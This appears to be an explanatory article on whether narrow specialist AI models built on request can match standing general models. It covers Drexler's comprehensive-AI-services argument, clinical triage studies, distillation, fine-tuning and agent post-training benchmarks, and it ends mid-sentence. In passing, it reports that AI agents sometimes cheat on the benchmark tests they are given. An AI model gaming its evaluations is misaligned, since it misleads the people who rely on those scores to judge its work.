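# Specialized AI systems built on request versus standing general systems

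## What are the two ways of providing AI, and what is being compared?

An organization that supplies artificial intelligence (AI) can run one broadly capable system and give it every task, or it can maintain the means to build systems and make a new one for each kind of task when someone asks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples of the first approach. The second is older. Translation programs, face recognition and speech transcription began as separate systems, each trained for its own job. Eric Drexler, previously known for his work on nanotechnology, made the case for the second approach in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that it can eventually deliver everything the first can, with no loss of efficiency. His case concerned safety as well as economics, because if specialized systems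 built on request can cover every task, nobody has a strong reason to build a single all-purpose system that might be hard to control.

### One pile of letters, sorted twice

A hospital rheumatology clinic treats joint and autoimmune disease. Family doctors send it letters about their patients, and a senior specialist usually reads them to decide who must come in tomorrow and who can wait a year.

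In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, Roberts (2026) used 23 general-purpose language models to sort referral letters by urgency. These are programs that their makers had already trained on broad collections of text and that respond to written instructions. None received further training. Roberts gave each model a paragraph of instructions (a prompt) and a letter, and the model returned one of five categories, from "within a day" to "within twelve months". Every model was tested on twenty letters, three times with a short prompt and three times with a longer one that explained the clinic's priorities and named typical conditions for most of the categories. The larger and more expensive models were more accurate with the short prompt, but not with the longer one. The best models agreed with a panel of four rheumatologists on 18 of the 20 letters.

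The score is slightly inflated because a rheumatologist wrote the letters for the test, and the panel accepted either of two neighboring categories for eight of them. Some models also put urgent patients too far down the queue, though the four rheumatologists all picked the same category in only half the cases. But the setup required only a paragraph of text.

Hospitals have also tried specialized systems. Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis of the use of natural language processing*, reviewed ten studies in which researchers built a model to sort one kind of referral. For a British rheumatology service, one team trained a language model on 1,264 past letters and a second model on 1,181 sets of blood results, then combined the two to estimate whether a patient had inflammatory arthritis. In a pilot on 88 new referrals, the combination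 did about as well as the clinicians, scoring 0.81 against their 0.79 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. It might save roughly eight hours of reading a week. A Chilean group had 2.1 million labeled letters, and its system went into live use in a hospital, where it caught 87 misclassified referrals among 4,472 in seven months. A model for spinal surgery, built from 413 letters, separated urgent from non-urgent cases only somewhat better than chance. Of the ten projects, only the Chilean one had got beyond a prototype.

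This doesn't show which way is better, because the systems did different tasks. The British model estimates whether one group of diseases is present. Roberts's models chose among five waiting times and could also have drafted the reply to the family doctor. If the clinic changes its categories, someone can rewrite a general model's prompt the same afternoon, but a trained classifier needs letters labeled with the new categories. However, a model small enough to run inside the hospital keeps patients' records there and may cost almost nothing per letter.

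The 23 models are *standing general systems*, meaning they are already trained and ready for almost any task. The arthritis model is a specialist. A specialist is *on-demand* if someone builds it only after a user asks for it.

### Why services might be enough

Drexler objected that a common picture of advanced AI conflated several things that engineers keep separate. In that picture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made familiar, progress leads to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single agent that can perform any intellectual task, improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

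The main distinction is between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he solves hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, his solutions would be just as brilliant. The two abilities usually occur together in humans, but in AI they are routinely separated. A training process does the learning, and the product customers receive can be fixed software that learns nothing more. Anyone can copy its skills by downloading it. A system that performs one task superbly therefore doesn't need the machinery for learning others, and Drexler saw little reason for an online translation service to also do the work of an AI developer.

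Drexler in effect places generality in the process that develops AI systems rather than in the systems it produces. He treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and a system can develop a new capability without being changed itself. He defines an *AI service* as one that delivers bounded results on a task, using bounded resources and time. Building a new service is itself such a task, so a collection that includes the service of building more can extend itself to any job people want done. Drexler calls the limiting case *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS). In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the "comprehensive" in CAIS fills the role of the "general" in AGI.

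From this, Drexler concluded in the heading of section 12 of the report that "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He argued that users care about the scope, quality and reliability of a service and how easily they can acquire it, "in terms of time, cost, and human effort". No particular service needs every competence, and meeting a growing demand for services requires a general ability to produce them, not a product that contains them all. Drexler also made an argument from engineering. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record, because designers who count costs remove whatever the task does not use. He concluded that the services model solves its problems "without sacrificing efficiency or generality".

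The preceding argument does not fully support the word "efficiency". Separating learning from competence shows that developers can make specialists without deploying the general machinery that produces them. It does not show that this is as quick or as cheap as asking a system that already has the skill. This gap was easy to overlook in 2019 because no such system was on the market. Drexler could fairly write that generality in current AI was "a challenge, not a default", and he found it hard to imagine what a single system that generalized across all human knowledge could mean. By July 2026, Roberts could choose from 23 ready-made models to read rheumatology letters, so specialists now compete with general systems that are sold at listed prices.

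### Tiles, gaps and first-use costs

Drexler uses a picture he calls *task space* to explain how a request would find its specialist. Every possible task is a point, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region, like a tile on a floor. Broader services are larger tiles, and bare floor marks the tasks for which no service yet exists.

He meant this partly as a way of thinking and partly as a design. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as lists of numbers (*vectors*, or *embeddings*), arranged so that similar things get similar vectors. A system could do the same for tasks and services. The vector for a task would encode the kind of work, the subject, the form of the output and constraints such as how fast the answer must come. To find a service, the system looks for the service vectors nearest to the task vector. A common measure of nearness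 is cosine similarity:

cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (‖q‖ ‖s‖)

Here q is the vector for the task and s is the vector for a service. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and close to 0 for two random directions in a space of many dimensions. Looking up a service this way takes almost no time. Drexler cited an algorithm that finds the hundred nearest neighbors among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, on one processor.

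The delay comes when no existing service fits the request. If a service for sorting rheumatology letters exists, the clinic's request lands on that tile and is answered at once. If the nearest tile is a service that sorts radiology letters, it is a promising starting point that further training may adapt. If no tile is close, the request goes to a *metalearning* system, which has learned how to produce trained models for new tasks and makes one on demand. Drexler described this system as a "broad but high-latency tile", meaning that it covers many tasks but the first person to request a new one has to wait. It also has "first-use costs", in data and in computing for the training. Behind it he placed a broader and more expensive backstop of AI research and development services that would search for new architectures, training algorithms and data sets.

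He thereby identified the arrangement's weak point himself, though he did little to measure it. Later in the report, he estimated that a machine costing $150,000 in 2017 could train the image and speech recognizers of the day in hours and a translation system in weeks. He considered this fast because people need months or years to learn the same skills. That may be the right comparison for a developer, but a clinic with a letter to process will compare the wait with the time a standing general system takes to reply. Collecting data may even require more resources than computing, since the British team needed more than a thousand letters from past patients before it could train its classifier.

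### Ways of making a specialist

Several methods can fill a gap in the floor, and they differ a good deal in what they demand of the builder.

*Training from scratch* starts with a network whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are random, and adjusts them using examples of the task. The builder can make the network as small as the task allows, but the network can learn only from those examples.

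*Fine-tuning* takes a *base model*, one already trained on a broad body of material, and continues its training on examples of one task. Gondara, Sayle and colleagues (2025), in *Small or Large?*, measured the effect on pathology reports from a Canadian cancer registry. RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, had an F1 score of 0.34 at picking out reportable tumors without any training on that task. After fine-tuning on 40,000 labeled reports, it scored 0.96. They also tried an intermediate step, *further pretraining*, in which a model is trained on a million unlabeled reports from the registry before the labeled ones. This made little difference on the easy task. On the hardest task, which had only 1,000 labeled reports, it raised the score of a model already trained on clinical text from 0.78 to 0.89.

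An *adapter* gets a similar result while training far fewer numbers. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the base model and learns a small correction to it. For a d × d table of weights W in the base model, LoRA learns two thin tables, B (d × r) and A (r × d), and the adapted model uses W + BA. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the builder trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Aljohani, McKinley and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, used a memory-saving variant to adapt an open model of 7 billion weights to pediatric emergency triage, partly to protect patient privacy. *Prefix tuning*, a related method, trains a few vectors placed before the input. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) compares these options on one triage task. LoRA did well across several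 families of models, although full fine-tuning was best for some of the smaller models.

A *hypernetwork* is a network that outputs the weights of another network, such as an adapter, from a written description of a task, so each task doesn't need its own training run. *Distillation* trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher, which helps when a capable general model exists and human labels are scarce.

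*Prompting* means putting instructions, sometimes with worked examples, into a model's input. It changes no weights, so the model is still the standing general system, however long the prompt. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage*, Cardoso-Teixeira, Ambrósio and colleagues (2026) asked general models to sort 3,831 real Portuguese eye-clinic referrals into 16 categories from instructions alone, then repeated the task with 957 labeled referrals as examples.

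| Method | What changes | What the builder needs | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | All weights, from a random start | Many examples of the task | Low, if the network is small |
| Fine-tuning | Weights of the base model | Labeled examples | Same as the base model |
| Adapter or prefix | A small added set of numbers | Labeled examples | About the same as the base model |
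| Hypernetwork | An adapter, generated in one step | A description of the task, and a hypernetwork someone has trained | About the same as the base model |
| Distillation | Weights of a smaller student | A teacher, and inputs for it to answer | Lower than the teacher's |
| Prompting | Nothing | Instructions, perhaps examples | Same model, plus the cost of a longer input |

Specializing a model does not in itself make it cheaper to run. A fine-tuned model with 70 billion weights does as much arithmetic for each word as it did before. The saving comes from using a smaller model. A hospital, for example, saves money when fine-tuning makes a small model good enough to take over work that a very large one was doing. Most of these methods also start from a large model that someone has already trained broadly. This dependence is relevant to Drexler's 2023 update of his model.

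### Time, cost and transfer

Drexler's criteria of time, cost and human effort are a fair test of his claim of efficiency, provided the specialized system does the job well enough to be worth having.

The total time consists of *build time*, from the request to a usable specialist, and *response time*, which a finished system takes to answer one query. For the user, a standing general system has no build time because it already exists. A small specialist may answer each query faster once it is built. A person with one urgent question and a service with a continuous stream of queries could therefore prefer different systems.

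Cost divides the same way, into what the builder pays once and what each answer costs afterwards. Human effort, mostly labeling and checking, belongs largely to the first part. The *break-even volume* is the number of queries at which the savings per answer have repaid the cost of building. Drexler emphasized amortization, meaning that when N deployed systems share the cost of training, each bears only 1/N of it. This is correct, but it also helps the general system, perhaps more, because every task brought to a general model spreads its training cost further. A specialist can spread its cost over only one kind of work, which may be as little as a single clinic's letters.

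*Transfer* is improvement on one task that comes from having learned others, and it does not appear on a bill. Drexler expected little of it between distant subjects. He argued that many blocks of specialized knowledge hardly depend on each other, and researchers at the time had trouble getting transfer even across a range of similar games. As a substitute, he proposed that any system could call on an existing service, making a skill learned in one context available wherever the same subtask comes up. It is far from clear that calling on another service is as good as sharing knowledge inside one network, and Matthew Barnett later revised the services model in light of the success of broadly trained models.

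### Narrow or general, tool or agent

The phrase "AGI agent" combines two properties that can occur separately. One is breadth, the range of tasks a system can handle. The other is whether the system is an *agent*, which chooses and carries out actions itself, or a *tool*, which returns information for a person to act on.

Examples in Drexler's talk show that a system's breadth and its agency are separate properties. Translation is a narrow task, but a system would do it better if it knew history, chemistry and human motives, so its knowledge might be immense. It would still only turn one string of characters into another, and Drexler would not call it an agent. A self-driving car is an agent because it plans and acts in the world, but all it does is drive. The models in Roberts's test are general, but they served as tools there, since each only returned a category and a reason. If a clinic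 connected one of them to its booking system and let it schedule patients, the clinic would have a general agent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four separate dimensions, which *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) lists as autonomy, efficacy (the ability to act directly on an environment), goal complexity and generality. An agent can rank high on one and low on another. They grade generality on five levels, the highest of which covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, recounts their objection to an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues that had only the grades "narrow" and "general". A system that sorted referral letters for every department of a hospital would rank low on the five-level scale, though above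 the arthritis classifier.

The distinction affects what can count as evidence against Drexler, who did not object to agents as such. He treated them as useful products of AI development, and said in the talk that "agents are great" and that the question is what kind and for what scope. If competition favors systems that act over systems that only advise, as the essayist Gwern Branwen has argued, the winners might still be narrow agents, each built for one job. A general model that never acts could be stronger evidence against his claim, if it answered sooner and more cheaply than anyone could build and run a specialist.

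## Can a small purpose-built model match a large general one at its own task?

A small purpose-built model often can match a large general one at its own task. When a task has a fixed set of answers and thousands of labeled examples exist, small models trained on those examples usually do at least as well as the large general models tested against them. But most of these tests give the small model more information about what counts as a right answer, so they are better evidence that small models can do as well or better than of how much better they are. Many small models are also trained on a larger model's output, and their quality depends partly on how well that training works.

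### How a small model learns from a large one

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name and its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They started from the fact that a trained classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information that the correct label alone does not. For example, a classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot.

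Suppose a large model, the teacher, sorts referral letters into three waiting times. It first computes a raw score for each category, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for category i and T is a number called the *temperature*, normally 1. If the logits for "within a week", "within a month" and "within a year" are 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. The last is too small to have much effect on a student's training. At T = 4 the probabilities become 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. The order is the same, but the student now gets a clear signal that this letter is much closer to a month than to a year. These softened probabilities are called *soft targets*, and the correct category alone is called the *hard label*.

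To train the student, the builder runs the teacher on every training example and stores its soft targets. The student then processes the same examples at the same temperature, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a mixture of two errors:

loss = α · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student) + (1 − α) · CE(label, student)

The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when the two softened distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The second is the cross-entropy (CE) with the hard label, computed at T = 1, which is large when the student gives the correct category a low probability. The number α sets the balance between them. A higher temperature shrinks the corrections from the soft targets by a factor of roughly T², so multiplying by T² keeps the teacher's influence from fading. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

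Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by giving the hard labels much less weight than the teacher's probabilities. The best temperature depended on the size of the student. On handwritten digits, a network with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but one with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. A high temperature trains the student to match even the teacher's scores for very improbable answers, and a tiny student seems to do better without matching those scores.

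In the same experiments, a large network made 67 errors on the test digits, a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146, and the smaller one trained on the large network's soft targets made 74. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the ordinary version had none of the usual protections against overfitting. The researchers also tried removing every 3 from the smaller network's distillation training set. After they corrected a single number in the finished network, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of being a 3 that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

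Dey and Kumar (2026), in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, isolated the effect of the soft targets on more commercial data. Their teacher has 53 million weights and makes predictions from tables, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their student for that task has 8,546 weights. Across six data sets, the students kept between 95% and just over 100% of the teacher's accuracy, using α = 0.7 and T = 2. Dey and Kumar then trained the same students with α = 0, so that only the hard labels counted. The comparison showed that the soft targets added 2 to 7 points of AUC, the chance (in percent) that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

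Builders of specialized language models usually have the teacher write answers, then fine-tune the student on that text. This avoids the need for the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell large models seldom provide in full. It loses some information per example but can transfer long chains of reasoning. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) examined students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The students' training set held about 800,000 samples, most of them with step-by-step working. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 49% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 30% for an ordinary Llama of the same size and 47% for one with 70 billion weights. On competition mathematics, the three models scored 50%, 10% and 23%, respectively.

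### When a student can beat its teacher

A model that learns by imitation can surpass its teacher if the builder trains it only on the teacher's good answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OraclePhys*, tested this with a model that served as its own teacher. The model reads a description of a steel frame and must name the story that deforms most under a sideways load, and a physics program computes the exact answer. The researchers took an 8-billion-weight model that they had already trained on the task, had it answer each of a set of harder problems 50 times, and trained it further on only the answers that the program scored highly. Its accuracy on new frames, taller than any in its training set, rose from 66% to 75%, about as much as when they trained it on the program's own answers.

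Most tasks have no physics program to do the filtering, so builders use weaker checks. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to extract 26 kinds of information from contracts, such as the governing law or the notice period. A large general model wrote the training labels, a panel of language models scored them, and software checked that each quoted clause appeared in the contract.

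True labels have a similar effect. Where the teacher is wrong, the second term of the loss pulls the student away from the teacher's answer. A small student can't match the soft targets exactly, and Hinton's team found that it helps if the student errs toward the correct answer.

The student also has less to learn. A general model's weights have to handle poetry, programming and law, while a specialist can use all of its weights for one kind of input. The number of weights may therefore hardly matter on a narrow task. For example, *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports F1 scores for tuned models that extract the merchant from the text of a bank transaction. A model with 0.8 billion weights scored 94.75%, one with 4 billion scored 96.60% and one with 8 billion scored 96.75%. The largest model had ten times as many weights as the smallest and scored two percentage points higher, though the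 models came from different families, so size was not the only difference.

These advantages have limits, because a student may be too weak for its teacher, a problem researchers call the *capacity gap*. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula that predicts how good a student will be from its size, the amount of text it learns from and the quality of its teacher. A better teacher helps until the student can no longer follow it, after which further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse. The gap depends on the difference in learning ability between the two, and size is only part of that ability.

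By the same formula, distillation beats ordinary training when the student's training text or computing is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and when the teacher already exists or will have other uses. Given enough data, ordinary training catches up. A developer who wants one good small model and has no teacher should train it directly, because the computing needed to train a teacher would improve the student more if used on the student itself. Busbridge and colleagues studied broad pretraining on web text, not adaptation to one task, so their thresholds don't carry over to a clinic's classifier. The two conditions probably still apply, and a clinic with a thousand letters and access to a commercial model meets both.

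A student model also cannot learn information that its labels omit. Li and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same descriptions of building frames and varied only the form of the answer. Copies that learned to rank all the stories by deformation found the weakest story in 86% of taller frames, up from 25% before training. Copies that learned only whether a frame passed or failed its limit were no better at finding the weakest story than the untrained model. This matters when building a specialist from existing records, because many organizations have stored their decisions but not the reasons for them.

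### Small models against the frontier

Claims that small specialists could beat the best general models date from well before the current generation. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) trained small models on a large model's answers and the reasons it gave for them. These small models usually did better than PaLM, then one of Google's largest models, even when PaLM had worked examples in its prompt. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the winning small model was 45 times smaller than PaLM. *LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented 310 models tuned with adapters as rivals to GPT-4. PaLM and GPT-4 are both now far behind the frontier.

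*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. It covers relation extraction, in which a model sees a sentence with two names marked and must choose the relation between them from a fixed list. If the sentence mentions that Headley graduated from Northrop High School, the answer is "educatedAt". Christou and Tsoumakas tuned five open models of between 360 million and 3 billion weights in six ways each, using one consumer graphics card and at most 200,000 examples per run. They compared the resulting 30 specialists with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine public data sets. The two general models received an instruction and the list of permitted relations, but no examples.

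On the seven data sets of news, web and encyclopedia text, the best specialist led on every one and averaged an F1 of 0.84, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A specialist with only half a billion weights reached 0.83, and a sixfold increase in size within its model family brought no improvement on these data sets. RoBERTa, the 125-million-weight model from the cancer-registry study, also averaged 0.83 when trained separately on each data set. Since this much older and smaller kind of model does as well, the advantage must come from the training examples and not from the design of the newer small models.

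Three other studies from 2026 support the same conclusion on different tasks. Lincoln and colleagues compared their contract model with five general ones on 24 contracts that lawyers had annotated. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes an open model tuned to sort documents into seven categories, such as medical records, passwords and harmless text, so that an organization could find sensitive files without sending them to an outside company. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Walmart trained RoBERTa on 21,000 labeled survey comments to assign each comment to one of 16 topics.

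| Study and task | Tuned model | Best general model | What the general model received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christou and Tsoumakas: relations in general text | 0.84 F1 | 0.69 (GPT-5.4) | Instruction and list of labels |
| Lincoln and colleagues: contract terms | 0.84 F1 | 0.82 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | Instruction and output format |
| Dobrovolskyi: sensitive documents | 95.0% accuracy | 79.9% (best of several commercial models) | Instruction and list of labels |
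| Mathur and colleagues: survey comments | 0.96 F1 | 0.83 (GPT-3.5) | Instruction and up to nine examples |

The contract result is best read as a tie. The lead is two hundredths on 24 documents, the paper gives no confidence intervals, and its authors work for Onit, which owns the tuned model. GPT-5.4 found more of the correct terms than the tuned model but also returned more wrong ones, and a lawyer may care far more about missed terms than wrong ones, or the reverse.

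### How fair are the comparisons?

A specialist model trained on thousands of graded answers learns the graders' habits as well as the task. The general model in these studies often works without that information. One of the Walmart comments consisted of the word "snack". GPT-3.5 put it under "no complaint", but the correct topic was "benefits" because the company counts snacks as a benefit. Mathur and colleagues examined 100 cases that RoBERTa got right and GPT-3.5 got wrong. In 42 of them, GPT-3.5 chose a broader topic than the correct one, such as "communication" for a comment about working hours. A new employee would make the same mistakes until they had read a page of guidelines.

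In Dobrovolskyi's study, the same open model scored 86.3% before any tuning, with instructions alone. This was higher than every commercial model in the test, including some that were much more capable in general. The commercial models probably used the seven categories differently from the author, and the test counted this as error. It's hard to believe that the untuned model understood the documents better. It also scored only 19.0% when choosing among 51 finer subcategories, so the labels were clearly hard to apply from a description.

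In the relation-extraction study, an answer counted only if it matched the permitted label exactly. About 13% of GPT-5.4's answers on the two literary data sets were not valid labels, and the researchers dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro from the comparison because it rarely produced a valid one. The fiction data set's annotations are questionable, because GPT-4o wrote them and used 90 relations outside the scheme it was supposed to follow. The specialist beat the better general model by 42 points on that data set, and by 8 or 9 points on the biographical data set, which people annotated. The smaller lead is better evidence of a difference in ability, because part of the larger one may measure only how well a model can imitate GPT-4o.

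Christou and Tsoumakas gave their two strongest specialists two worked examples in the prompt and gave the general models none, so they also tested a specialist without examples. It averaged 0.82 and still led on all seven general data sets, so the prompt examples alone don't explain the specialists' lead. However, this specialist had already trained on a great many examples, so the test removed the difference in prompts but not the larger difference in training.

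The comparison is better when the general model gets some examples or a careful prompt. In the few studies that did this, the gap usually narrowed but did not close. Better prompts raised GPT-3.5 from 0.79 to 0.83 on the Walmart comments. *MELABenchv1* (2025) compares prompted general models with small tuned ones in Maltese, a language with little training text. With one example in the prompt, the best general models nearly matched the small ones at judging whether a text was positive or negative, but they stayed well behind on most other tasks.

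It is less clear how many examples tuning needs before it outperforms prompting. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), the same models did as well with three examples in the prompt as after tuning on 5,000. Tuning kept improving with more data, but adding examples to the prompt eventually made the answers worse, with a sharp drop beyond about 900. That would favor the standing general system for any task with only a few hundred examples. However, the models had 7 and 14 billion weights, and newer ones may make better use of a long prompt.

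The steel-frame study comes closest to a fair test against a recent model. With no examples, Claude Opus 4.8 found the weakest story in about half of the harder problems, roughly the same as a 30-line formula. Even when given 32 solved problems, it did no better than the formula. The tuned 8-billion-weight model led it by 30 percentage points. The physics program settles every answer and there is no list of labels, so the general model can't have lost on a matter of convention. But it had no tools, and the researchers concede that a model with tools would probably solve the task, since it could run the kind of simulation that produced the answers. It would then not have to work out the answer from a description, which an engineer would never do.

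### Familiar test data and old opponents

Developers usually test specialized models on data from the same source as the training data. The contract model was trained and tested on filings from one American public database, and only on contracts in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 terms. Dobrovolskyi wrote his main test set after training, but it was synthetic, as was more than half of the training data. He also measured 93.8% accuracy on 500 public documents, which is reassuring, but most of them came from collections that had also supplied training examples, such as the Enron emails.

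This can be a fair test. If next year's letters to a clinic look like last year's, a test on held-out letters measures what the clinic wants to know. But it can't predict how well the model will do when a new group of family doctors starts writing in.

Overlap between training and test data is a more definite error. Christou and Tsoumakas found that 23% of the test examples in the biographical data set also appeared word for word in its training set. Without those examples, the best specialist lost 1.4 points of F1 and GPT-5.4 lost 1.2, so the overlap explains almost none of the gap. General models can also benefit from leaks, since their makers train them on much of the public internet, where old benchmarks and their answers are available. In one of the nine data sets, the types of the two names determine the relation, so a lookup table scores 100%.

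Outdated comparison models cause more trouble. The Walmart paper appeared in October 2026, but its general model is GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by then. Its estimate of labeling costs dates from 2023, so the experiments may date from then too. No company today faces the choice that the paper tested. The relation-extraction study used the much newer GPT-5.4, but with its default settings, under which it does no extended reasoning before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

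### What kind of task allows a match?

Specialists do badly on inputs unlike those they trained on. The steel-frame model coped with differently worded descriptions and with buildings taller than any in its training set, but when the researchers gave it an equivalent problem about heat flow, its answers were in the right format and no better than chance. Some of the relation-extraction specialists failed in less predictable ways. One with 3 billion weights averaged 0.28 because it answered with labels from the wrong data set. Another scored zero because it began writing out its reasoning instead of giving a label. Including two examples in the prompt, during both tuning and testing, prevented both failures, but a general model doesn't usually need such precautions.

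Free-form language is a related weakness. In Dey and Kumar's system, a tiny student model makes predictions from customer data, but something must first turn a question like "what if customer 123 had a Master's degree" into a structured request. An untuned 3-billion-weight model did this correctly 58% of the time, compared with 98% for a commercial general model with a constrained output format. Tuning would no doubt have helped the small model, but Dey and Kumar kept the general model for reading questions and used the specialist for predictions.

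The evidence on long reasoning is less clear. The DeepSeek student models show that a small model can learn it, and one with 8 billion weights outperformed an ordinary model almost nine times its size. But the larger model had not received the same training, so the result tells us little about how a small reasoning model compares with a large one that has. The student was also hardly a narrow specialist, since it was trained on about 800,000 samples covering many subjects. None of these studies compares small and large models on open conversation, where a small specialist loses most of what makes it competitive because users can raise any subject and it has no list of permitted answers to learn.

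A specialist model can also pass hard cases to a general one. Mathur and colleagues sent a comment to GPT-3.5 only when RoBERTa's confidence in its answer was below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 of 0.975, higher than either model alone. A specialist may therefore not need to handle every input to match a general model's quality, as long as its confidence is low on the inputs it is likely to get wrong.

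The most reliable predictor of a match is a supply of labeled examples whose answers are correct and contain what the user wants to know. The weak spinal-surgery model described earlier had only a few hundred letters to learn from, while the cancer registry's most accurate model had tens of thousands of reports. Training on unlabeled text adds little when labels are plentiful. Christou and Tsoumakas further trained one of their models on about 80 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of literature before tuning it, and its scores changed by at most 0.002. Similar training helped the cancer registry more, on a task with few labels.

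A small model is also more likely to match a large one when the inputs are short and similar, the answers come from a fixed list, and the difficulty lies in local conventions that a general model could not have learned. It is less likely to do so when the task is hard because it requires broad knowledge or a chain of inferences. In the relation-extraction study, the smallest specialized models tended to answer "no relation" when a sentence only implied a relation.

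Sorting rheumatology letters has most of the favorable features. The letters are short and similar, they fall into five categories, and a busy clinic has years of past decisions. But rheumatologists often disagree about the right category, as Roberts's panel did. A specialist model trained on one doctor's decisions would learn that doctor's habits, and its score would depend on who graded the test.

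## Can AI agents build a specialist when asked?

Research teams built the specialists described so far. They chose the data and the base model, ran the training and decided what counted as a good result. Drexler's model requires a service that does this work on request, and AI agents can now do a large part of it. Given a small base model, a published test and ten hours, the best agents can train the model to perform fairly close to the developer's released version, and on some tasks better. But real requests rarely come with a ready-made test, and agents sometimes cheat on the test they are given.

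### From a request to a working system

Suppose the rheumatology clinic asks a development service for a system to sort its letters. The service first has to interpret the request, for example by working out whether the clinic wants the system to pick out letters that belong in another department. Then it has to define success, which includes deciding how many needlessly early appointments to accept in order to find one more urgent patient. After that it must obtain data, choose a base model, train it, test the result and deploy it. Deployment means connecting the system to the hospital's records and monitoring whether it keeps working well.

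*Prompt2Model*, which Viswanathan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to automate most of this sequence. The user wrote the kind of prompt they would give a chatbot. The program searched public collections for a suitable data set and base model, had GPT-3.5 write additional training examples, and then fine-tuned and tested a small model. The resulting models beat GPT-3.5 on two of three tasks and were up to 700 times smaller. However, the program followed a fixed series of steps, so it couldn't diagnose a failed training run and try something else.

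AI agents can build a specialist when asked. In this work, an agent is a language model inside a *harness*, software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step. It can search the web for data, write a training program, and use the error messages to fix the program when it crashes.

### Ten hours on one graphics card

In March 2026, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues published *PostTrainBench*, which measures how well AI agents can build specialist models through *post-training* without human help. Post-training is the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions and does useful tasks. Each agent receives a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and one Nvidia H100, a data-center graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. It has up to ten hours to make the model as good as possible at that one benchmark.

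The four base models have between 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. They are two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and Google's Gemma 3. The seven benchmarks cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), Python programming (HumanEval), function calling (BFCL), creative writing (Arena-Hard) and health advice (HealthBench). Function calling means writing an exact command for another program. Each agent has to build a specialist for every pairing of base model and benchmark, 28 in all. It may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or submit somebody else's model.

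The benchmark covers only the middle of the job that a clinic would need done:

| Step | Who does it in PostTrainBench | What the clinic would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | The organizers, in a sentence | Explain what the system is for |
| Define success | The organizers, by choosing a published test | Decide which errors matter most |
| Obtain data | The agent | Release its letters and check their labels |
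| Choose a base model | The organizers | Little, since software can compare several |
| Train | The agent | Nothing except pay |
| Test | The agent during the build, the organizers at the end | Keep some letters back for its own test |
| Deploy | Nobody (the agent only saves a working model) | Connect the system to its records and monitor it |

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma 3 at writing Python functions. The untrained model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent found a public collection of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. This would have taken almost fifteen hours, but the command timed out after nearly six, and the agent started again with 20,000 examples. It then found that the trained model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing, downloaded the file, and measured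 a score of 28.7%. A final round of training raised the score to 37.3%, with forty minutes left. The agent recovered from every problem, but it wasted more than half its time on a training run that could not have finished in time.

### How the score works

Rank and colleagues compare each agent's models with two others: the untrained base model and the official instruction-tuned version, which the developer made from the same base model for general use. They average an agent's results on each benchmark over the four base models, and combine the seven averages using these weights:

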